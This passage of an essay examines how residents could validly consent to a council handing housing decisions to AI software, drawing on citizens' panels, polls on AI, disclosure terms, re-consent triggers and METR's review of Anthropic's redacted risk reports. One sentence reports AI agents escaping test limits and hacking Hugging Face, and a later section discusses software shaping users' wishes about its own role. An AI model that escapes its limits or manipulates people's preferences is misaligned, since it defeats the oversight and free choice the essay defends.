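A citizens' panel deals better with the problem of understanding. The council would pick, say, 50 residents by lot and pay them to spend several weekends questioning officers, applicants and the supplier. Ireland used a similar panel before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Its 99 randomly selected citizens heard evidence and recommended a change, and then the whole electorate voted.

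The vote mattered because a panel's approval shows at most what other residents might say if they had also studied the plan. A random draw can also miss the people with the most to lose. With 4% of adults on the housing list, a panel of 50 would include two applicants on average, but it would have about a 13% chance of including none. The council should reserve places for applicants.

The engineering textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposes a group of this kind as a proxy. The members would share the interests and risks of the people they represent, and would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel points out that Martin and Schinzinger leave it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, the result may be a good way to respect people's autonomy, but it is doubtful that it still counts as informed consent.

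Researchers who work on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, have sought permission from whole communities because individuals cannot opt out of exposure to released mosquitoes. In 2019 the project Target Malaria released sterile, genetically modified mosquitoes in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, with the village's agreement. Those insects carried no gene drive, but the project hoped to use one eventually. A working gene drive would spread beyond Bana, so it is hard to see how one village could authorise it. Local agreement also did not prevent the national government from halting the project in 2025.

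Geoengineering has an even wider reach. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for later research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The flight would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people, still objected, largely because of what the research might lead to, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The careful resident in the council example could likewise object that the letters are a harmless first step in a series she doesn't want to help start, but she has no organisation behind her.

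### Treating the system as an experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental when it first appeared, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, gives tests of predictive crime software and "smart city" projects as examples, and the council's system would be another.

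Such technologies pose what David Collingridge called the control dilemma. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know what it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually and learn from what happens, instead of trying to predict more, which is the usual response. He sets sixteen conditions for doing this, adapted from the Nuremberg Code and later rules for medical research.

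Four of the conditions replace individual consent. People must be informed, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, those affected must be able to influence how it runs and when it stops, and they must be able to withdraw. He adds conditions on fairness because a majority might otherwise sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. The experiment must protect vulnerable people or leave them out, unless they stand to gain particularly from it, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm must get compensation.

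This gives the council a workable plan for ranking. It would first test the software on old applications, since the first condition rules out experiments on people when there are other reasonable ways to learn. It would then try the system in one district for a year while officers carried on elsewhere, and keep the officers afterwards to avoid lock-in. An applicant who withdrew would still be on the shared list, but an officer could decide her place using the same published rules.

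At stage 4, nobody can withdraw from the city's housing budget except by moving away. The conditions don't strictly forbid the council from continuing, because van de Poel treats them as obligations that weightier moral reasons can override. That flexibility is reasonable for a general framework, but a council that badly wants to save money may convince itself that its reasons are weighty enough.

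The substitutes also differ in what they offer people who lose the argument or can't take part in it.

| Substitute | Outvoted residents | People outside the city | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Can campaign to reverse the result | No vote | No vote |
| Elected councillors | Can lobby, and vote them out later | No vote, though their own council can negotiate | Depend on councillors who look past the next election |
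| Panel drawn by lot | Get reasons, and perhaps changes to the plan | Can give evidence if the panel invites them | Someone can argue on their behalf |
| Community authorisation | Depend on how the community decides | Have a say only if the boundary includes them | No say |
| Conditions from van de Poel | Can influence the experiment, withdraw, and get compensation | The same, if they count as subjects | Benefit if the council avoids lock-in and irreversible harm |

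### People who do not exist yet

A child born in the city this year may apply for a home in 2046, under whatever rules the system has written by then. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks it is confused to complain, on behalf of people who don't exist yet, that a decision wrongs them because they never consented. He is writing about genetic changes that descendants inherit, but most of his argument also applies to institutions like the council.

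People who don't exist yet can't consent, and Gunderson argues that it makes no more sense to say they have failed to consent. Their later approval wouldn't help, because consent has to come before the act it permits. A man who steals a bicycle has still stolen it even if the owner later decides she doesn't mind. No one can consent on their behalf either. A doctor can often guess what an unconscious patient would want, but nobody knows what people several generations from now will value. Someone who fears other people's envy might not even want to be more intelligent.

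Requiring consent would also rule out too much. Parents could not spare their descendants Tay-Sachs disease, which kills most affected children within a few years, because those descendants had not consented.

Gunderson would instead protect future people's moral agency, meaning their ability to weigh moral reasons and act on them, whatever they turn out to want. This is a better basis than imaginary consent, but it doesn't protect enough. People could be good moral agents and still have no say in how their city houses them. A genetic change also happens once, before birth, whereas the housing system keeps making decisions. The child can't consent to the system being introduced, but in 2046 she could agree or object to keeping it, provided today's voters have left someone able to switch it off.

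### What people have said about advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute, an American campaign group, released the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and it has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

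The one-sentence statement doesn't specify which public has to buy in, how many people would be enough, or who would ask them. If a majority of Americans were enough, they could lift the ban for the whole world, while requiring nearly everyone on Earth to agree would probably make it permanent. Vagueness may help a petition attract signatures, but a government would have to settle these questions to turn this one into law.

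*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026), quotes co-founder Anthony Aguirre complaining that no developer had asked "humanity if this is OK". He added that the institute had asked and people found it unacceptable, but its poll covered only Americans. In that poll, 64% said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone who wanted some regulation, or had no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

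When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, Americans ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, and AI companies fourth. Many people apparently want someone competent to decide for them, which is closer to consenting to be governed than to wanting to approve each step.

Pollsters with less at stake also find Americans wary of AI. The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very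 important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports on a similar question, asked in February, that offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. The share who said "too quickly" was almost the same at 63%, but only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The polls were seven months apart and differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that some people who call the pace fine have no firm view, while those who call it too fast are more sure.

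*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for Our World in Data. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the wording changed the size of the gap. When Pew's June survey asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

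People in other countries see it differently. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). So neither an American majority that refuses a handoff nor an American company that accepts one can decide for all of humanity.

These answers express preferences, not permission or refusal. A respondent who says "about right" has not agreed to superintelligence, and one who says "too fast" may still want AI to read her X-rays. Even if every figure were reversed, the companies would have a popular product but no one's consent. But polls are good evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed.

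### Agreeing by carrying on

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a similar pattern across countries, with more fear for the future in rich countries where many people use AI every day. These findings weaken an argument a company might make, that the more than a billion people who now use AI show what they accept by using it.

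There is nothing inconsistent about this. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do, and still wish that nobody had one. Nor does use guarantee that people know what they are accepting. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, says that use seems to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". (Her team surveyed 5,154 adults online in the summer of 2026, though not from a random sample.)

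John Locke thought that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A Dots subscriber can leave easily by cancelling, but an applicant who stops using the council's housing system loses her chance of a home, so her continued use is weak evidence that she consents.

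### Is consent the wrong thing to ask for?

A sceptic might conclude that consent is the wrong standard for changes this large. In *Disconsents*, the American law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) make much of the case for that view without adopting it. They argue that US law relies more and more on consent, while unequal power, missing information and political polarisation make meaningful consent harder to get. Better disclosure helps only a little, because it leaves those conditions in place. Individual consent also fails to cover some harms to other people. A person who shares her data doesn't bear all the resulting harm, just as a resident who lets the housing system learn from her file may be helping it to judge her neighbours.

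In their view, the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent is mainly a means to another end and keeps failing to achieve it. If the council asks for consent only to protect applicants from bad decisions, it should probably stop collecting forms and spend the money on appeals and independent tests. But residents also have a claim to run their own city, even if somebody else could run it well, and tests don't satisfy that claim.

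Levinson and Pozen themselves call consent indispensable in a liberal legal order. They would rather repair the conditions around it, for instance by strengthening the weaker side, and they admit that this takes some choice away from individuals so that the group can have a real one. A trade union wins better terms for workers partly by making some of them pay fees they would rather not pay. A tenants' association with power to bargain over the housing contract would likewise bind tenants who had been happy with the council's first offer.

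The best reply to the sceptic is that a legitimate collective decision can serve much of the purpose of consent. Democracy depends on what political scientists call "losers' consent", the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result while still thinking it wrong. As Levinson and Pozen acknowledge, this is not consent in the ordinary sense. The losers accept the outcome out of political obligation, not because they chose it. So if residents vote to let software rank applications, the council may use it to rank an applicant who voted no, but it can't claim that she agreed.

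She has reason to accept defeat if the vote was fair, if the winners respect her basic rights, and if her side can win next time. Cutting the three posts threatens the last condition. Suppose that 1,500 people change their minds a year after the 51,000 to 49,000 vote. Her side now has a majority, but the officers have gone and the council can't do what the majority wants. A majority vote to demolish an old street is also irreversible, but the losers can still win the vote about the next street. If a city can't house anyone without the system, it has settled many later votes in advance.

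Sweden amends its constitution by two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them. The council could do the same for any handoff it would struggle to reverse. Opponents of the cut would then have an election campaign to change just over a thousand people's minds before the officers left.

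## What would have to be disclosed for the consent to be valid?

Whether the council collects ticked boxes or holds two votes with an election between them, it has to tell people what they are deciding. Nobody knows how the whole series of handoffs will turn out, but the council can tell people how it will make each later decision, because it settles that itself.

A woman who asks an estate agent to sell her house is in a similar position. The agent can't tell her what price he will get, but he can tell her whether he earns more from a quick sale, and they can agree on the lowest offer he may accept and how she can dismiss him. These are the terms of the delegation, and uncertainty about the future doesn't excuse him for withholding them.

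Sheehan and colleagues want people who delegate a choice to know how the person they delegate to will choose, by what values and for what purpose. The international rules for biobanks add access, commercial use and oversight to what must be disclosed. The council needs a longer list, because the AI it delegates to may gain new powers and become hard to dismiss.

### What the terms have to cover

The council should first disclose what it doesn't know. For each important unknown, it should tell residents whether anyone could find out, and how. It can learn how often the software gets letters wrong by trying it on old ones, but no one can find out how residents will feel after ten years of a machine's letters until someone has lived through those years. If the council says only that "AI involves uncertainty", residents can't tell that it could resolve some of that uncertainty with a test it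 hasn't run.

Sometimes researchers have run the test and the people affected never hear the result. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. In an early study it scored 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given one person with tuberculosis and one without, it had an 84% chance of giving the sick person the higher score. Yet patients don't learn that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check. (Brown and Yamoah worked from published accounts of such programmes, so some clinics may do better.)

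Residents also need to know who will decide on the next handoff, and by what values. The phrase "The council may extend the service" includes neither. The council would meet this requirement if a resident could name the body that decides, find out who sits on it, and predict roughly what it would refuse. If the council plans to ask the software for advice on expanding the software's role, the council should disclose that too.

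Limits on what the AI may decide let people rule out the outcomes they fear most, even when they can't predict the rest. But a promise that software will never decide who gets a home offers little protection unless someone independent of the supplier can detect a breach and stop it. If councillors could lift the limit by an ordinary vote next month, they should describe it to people as a plan.

The council should disclose who gains, because that affects how far residents can trust the advice they are given. In 1976 doctors at the University of California removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, and the university later patented a line of cells grown from it. California's Supreme Court held in 1990 that a doctor must tell a patient about any personal interest, whether in research or money, that might affect the doctor's judgement. Moore may have needed the operation anyway, but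 disclosure would have given him reason to question the advice more closely. If the supplier's fee rises with every function the council switches on, residents have a similar reason to question the supplier's enthusiasm for stage 2.

To show how reversible the decision is, the council could publish one figure each year estimating how long it would need before it could manage without the software if the software stopped today. It should also name the event that would sharply increase this figure. For ranking, for instance, the figure might be two weeks while experienced officers remain and more than a year once they have left.

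For residents, the closest equivalent to a surgeon's past cases is the record of earlier handoffs. A supplier will refer the council to satisfied customers, so the council should ask for a list of every city that bought the software, including those that dropped it, and tell residents how many later gave it more to do.

Some of the record of AI failures may be hard to get. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary science committee, wrote to the British AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). If she has to ask, a city council can't assume it would hear about failures elsewhere.

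Residents can't judge the software without knowing the alternatives, including having people keep doing the work. A fair comparison uses the staff's actual performance, including their mistakes and delays. In a Tanzanian clinic with no radiologist, the alternative may be a long wait for anyone to read the X-ray, and a patient who knows this may well prefer the software.

Finally, people need to know which events will end their consent. Otherwise the council can keep relying on old consent indefinitely. To choose those events well, the council first has to describe what might happen.

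### Ranges, scenarios and triggers

The council could easily print a single figure with more confidence than it can support, or could just as easily write that anything might happen, which is true but useless.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, avoided both. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

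METR also disclosed where its doubts came from. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for noise in the scores but assumes the method is right. Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. From these figures, a reader can see that the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise.

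Readers can easily miss such distinctions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) labels the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval, although METR had offered the range as its judgement of which values would not surprise it. So the council should explain in words what each of its ranges covers. If it tries the software on 500 old letters and finds 15 wrong replies, the standard formula gives an error rate between about 2% and 5%. That range allows for luck in which letters the council picked, but not for a new housing law that makes next year's letters harder to answer.

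The council can't calculate a range for what later councillors will want, but it can describe contrasting futures. In one, the software still answers letters five years from now and does nothing else. In another, it decides applications and hardly anyone in the office could take over. Two or four such scenarios work better than three, because people tend to take the middle one of three as the forecast. The council should not attach probabilities it can't defend, but it should not use deep uncertainty to hide its own opinions either. If most councillors privately expect to buy the ranking function, the council should tell residents, because that expectation is a fact about the present.

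Lempert and his colleagues at RAND advised policymakers to revise their strategies as they learn. The people revising a strategy could still do so without asking anyone, but later work on adaptive planning makes this easier to prevent. Warren Walker and two colleagues proposed in 2001 that planners choose signposts, which are facts to track, and triggers, which are values of those facts that call for action. Some triggers lead only to a small correction, while others show that the plan's basic assumptions have failed and the planners must start again.

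London's plan for tidal flooding is an example. The Environment Agency designed it around a sea level rise of roughly 90 centimetres by 2100, but made it adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Its staff track the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward work on the defences if it rises faster than expected. A Londoner can judge this plan without knowing how high the sea will be in 2090.

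The triggers that send planners back to the start matter most for consent. A re-consent trigger is an event, named in advance, that ends the old consent and requires the council to ask again. It must come early enough to leave residents a choice. If a new officer needs a year of training, "when the last officer leaves" is at least a year too late. Someone other than the supplier must be able to see that the event has happened. Staff should then take over automatically, so that nobody has to win a vote for the lapse to take effect.

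A list of triggers can't include an event nobody has thought of, so the council also needs an end date, which applies whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration already approves some changes to medical software before anyone has made them. Makers of AI devices often improve them after they go on sale, and a new application for every improvement would be slow, so a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the two together, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version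 of this advice.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays and plans to retrain it every six months on images from more hospitals. In its protocol, the company would specify the test images and promise to discard any version that misses more than 5% of collapsed lungs. In the impact assessment, it might consider whether fewer false alarms could mean more missed cases among children.

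The council could have its supplier write a plan like this for the letters. The panel would know which updates were coming, what test each had to pass and what would happen if one failed, and residents would not need to read about every update.

Such a plan covers only changes that the maker can describe, so it can't authorise a stage that nobody has thought of. The FDA also expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. The same plan can't cover turning software that flags collapsed lungs into software that decides who gets surgery. The council should copy this restriction, because moving from letters to ranking changes the purpose of its software.

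But the FDA judges whether a device will stay safe and effective, not whether patients want it. The plan also doesn't cover what happens if a hospital's radiologists gradually stop looking for collapsed lungs themselves. The council would have to answer both questions some other way.

### What Anthropic knew and what it published

The council can disclose only what it knows. It buys its software from a supplier, which may build on a model from a company such as Anthropic, and that company knows things about its models that the supplier and the council don't.

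In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version, which METR's staff could read. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

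Anthropic's public statement that it had not reached a doubling was defensible as a best guess, but it did not tell readers that the company thought it might have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

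For the November assessment, Anthropic let METR see internal data on training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down. That analysis is close to what the careful resident wanted to know when she asked where all this was going.

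A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text of the report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, repeating its reason and accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply of the same title that day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), accepted that there was a case against publication but saw no reason not to show the committee the report in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December.

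Byrne's argument is stronger. Publishing the redacted details might well harm the people the disclosure was meant to inform if it would help other companies build powerful AI faster, but that is no reason to withhold the details from a committee that would not publish them. Outsiders also can't take Anthropic's word for how much has to stay secret, because Anthropic would benefit commercially from the secrecy even if its worry about safety were groundless.

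Anthropic's solution is to let outside evaluators inspect information on the public's behalf. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but that evaluators with employee-like access can share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic wants these evaluators to hold no shares in the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that other scientists should see as much of an evaluator's evidence as possible, not just the conclusions, so that they can form their own views. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators have to make many debatable judgements. With the evidence, other scientists could also tell which evaluators do good work,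 and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, supports this. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did so partly because of evidence that came out later. It found that Anthropic's original report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a no. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have known about these problems.

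The council can't make Anthropic publish anything, but it can be open about the gaps, as METR was when it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The council could ask its supplier for a similar list and tell residents what the supplier withheld, why, who has seen that evidence on residents' behalf, and who paid those people.

### A page for the residents

The council could fit the main terms on one page. The page below is for stage 1, and its details are invented.

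> May software answer your routine letters about housing from 1 March? You would not be agreeing to anything else. The software may not rank applications, decide who gets a home or set the housing budget, and our contract keeps those functions switched off. When we tried it on 500 old letters, it got 15 wrong, while our staff had got 10 wrong. If new letters are like the old ones, expect 2 to 5 wrong replies in every 100. It did worse with people writing in a second language, with 3 wrong out of 60. The supplier will not show us how it trained the software, but a university team we paid has seen this in confidence. We do not know what future councillors will want. In five years the software may still only answer letters, or it may decide applications, with hardly any staff left who could do it. We cannot tell you how likely either is. No councillor plans to go further now, but the supplier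 sells a version that ranks applications and would earn more if we bought it. A panel of twelve residents, five of them waiting for a home, can block any new task and must put the people in greatest need first. None of its members works for us or the supplier. Before software could rank or decide applications, the council would also have to vote for it twice, with an election in between. In 2021 we let software sort parking appeals and promised that staff would check every decision. By 2023 they were checking one in ten, and we did not tell you. We could hire two more clerks instead, but that would leave less money for repairs. If you say no, a person will answer your letters within five working days, and the people who handle your application will not know what you chose. You can change your mind at any time, by phone or post. If we dropped the software altogether, temporary staff could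 take over within a week. Your permission ends, and a person answers your letters until you say yes again, if we decide to give the software any other kind of task; the panel checks 200 replies in a month and finds more than 12 wrong; the supplier changes the software and we have not repeated the 500-letter test; the panel publishes no check for two months; fewer than four of our staff still answer letters; a later council weakens the panel or the voting rule; or two years pass.

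The limit of 12 wrong replies is a compromise. If the true error rate stays at 3%, a monthly check of 200 replies will find six wrong on average, and more than 12 less than once in a hundred months. A limit of eight would be stricter, but chance alone would break it in about one month in seven, and residents would soon get tired of forms that meant nothing. If the true rate rose to 8%, the check would find more than 12 wrong replies in about four months out of five. The council might reasonably choose another limit, but it has to do so before the results come in.

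The trigger about missing checks is there because a council that wanted to avoid bad news could stop counting. The parking appeals will embarrass the council, but they give residents some evidence of how well it keeps its promises about human checks.

Longer documents, such as the contract and the test results, can go to the panel and the tenants' association. Residents should be able to read them too, but their answers should be valid even if they don't.

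### Asking residents to say it back

Nurses and doctors sometimes check that a patient has understood a treatment by asking her to explain it in her own words, a method called teach-back. The council could test its disclosure page this way with 40 residents, including people on the housing list and people who read slowly or in a second language. It should ask them to apply what they read as well as repeat it. One question might be, "Next spring the council wants software to rank applications. What happens to your permission?"

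A resident might answer, "It's only for letters. If they want it to do more they have to come back, and they don't know yet if they will." She has understood what matters most. Another might say, "It's fine, the panel has promised it won't get any bigger." He has mistaken the panel's power to block new tasks for a promise to block them, and others probably have too. If several people make this mistake, the council should rewrite the sentence and test it on 40 new residents.

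Suppose 36 of the 40 know that the software is not allowed to decide who gets a home. With so few people, the true share among all residents could be from about 77% to 96%. Even if it is 90%, 400 of the 4,000 people on the housing list are wrong about what they are permitting. Bromwich and Millum require a shared understanding of what the consent allows, and Dougherty requires at least that much, so those 400 have not validly consented on either view.

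A trial run can't fix this for each person, but a question on the form could help. Next to the box, the council could print "Does a yes let software decide who gets a home?" If someone ticks "yes", a member of staff should ring them before counting their answer. Staff don't need to ring someone who only forgets whether the panel has ten or twelve members.

### Does this ask too much?

Handing decisions to an AI requires more disclosure than hiring a new clerk for the housing office. One clerk doesn't take over the whole office within a few years, and colleagues can ask her why she wrote what she did. She also retires eventually, so nobody has to set a date for her to hand back her powers.

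A more serious objection is that all this takes time and money. The panel's monthly check takes about 17 hours at five minutes a reply, and the council also has to run the old-letter test and pay the panel. For a service that answers letters, this may be close to the most that is worth doing. A council that found it too much could shorten the trial and check fewer replies, as long as it admitted that its figures were less precise.

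More should be disclosed when the stakes are higher and the handover is harder to reverse. A Dots subscriber needs to be told far less than an applicant. A few lines might be enough, covering what the assistant may do without asking, when OpenAI may change the model behind it, what happened when earlier versions went wrong, and how to cancel. Before stage 3, the council would owe residents much more than one page of information, and might reasonably have to spend a year collecting it.

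The list also doesn't require anyone to disclose what can't be known. Villiger was right that a doctor can't owe a patient information that doesn't exist, and the council can meet the first requirement by writing "we don't know" wherever that is true. But the council itself settles who decides, what the limits are and when the permission ends, so it can't write "we don't know" about those. If it hasn't settled them, it hasn't finished designing what it is asking people to accept.

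### Does it ask too little?

The opposite objection is that a family could understand everything disclosed and still have no real choice. If the software replies in a day and the staff take three months, a family at risk of losing its place will choose the software. Disclosing the delay does not make the family any freer. The council has to change the offer, for instance by guaranteeing a human reply within five days and paying for the clerks needed to do so.

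Disclosure also can't supply missing alternatives. A council that has let its officers go can truthfully tell residents that it can't house anyone without the system. Residents will then understand their position but still have no other option. This part of the objection is correct, and it is why *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* relies on institutions that protect autonomy rather than on fuller information. Disclosure can help only before the officers leave, when residents who see staff numbers falling can still object.

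The hardest case is a system that changes what residents want. *Can AI be Consentful?* uses the term "autonomy trap" for consent that undermines a person's later choices. Knowing about an influence doesn't free people from it, so the council would do more good by keeping the software out of the discussion of its own future than by warning residents that ten years of friendly letters may make them fonder of software. People should write the consent forms, and the panel should send them.

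The council could also measure the influence by randomly picking one in ten of the residents who accept the software, with their agreement, to keep getting letters from staff. Suppose that after two years, 70% of those who got software letters would let the software rank applications, against 45% of those who got staff letters. Because residents were assigned at random, the letters probably caused most of the gap.

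The council couldn't tell from the gap whether the software's tone had won people over or they had learned that it makes few mistakes. To find out, the council could give both groups the same accurate record of the software's errors and ask again. If the staff-letter group then moved most of the way to 70%, the other group had mainly been responding to what it learned about the software's accuracy. If the staff-letter group stayed near 45%, the panel would have good reason to doubt the 70%.
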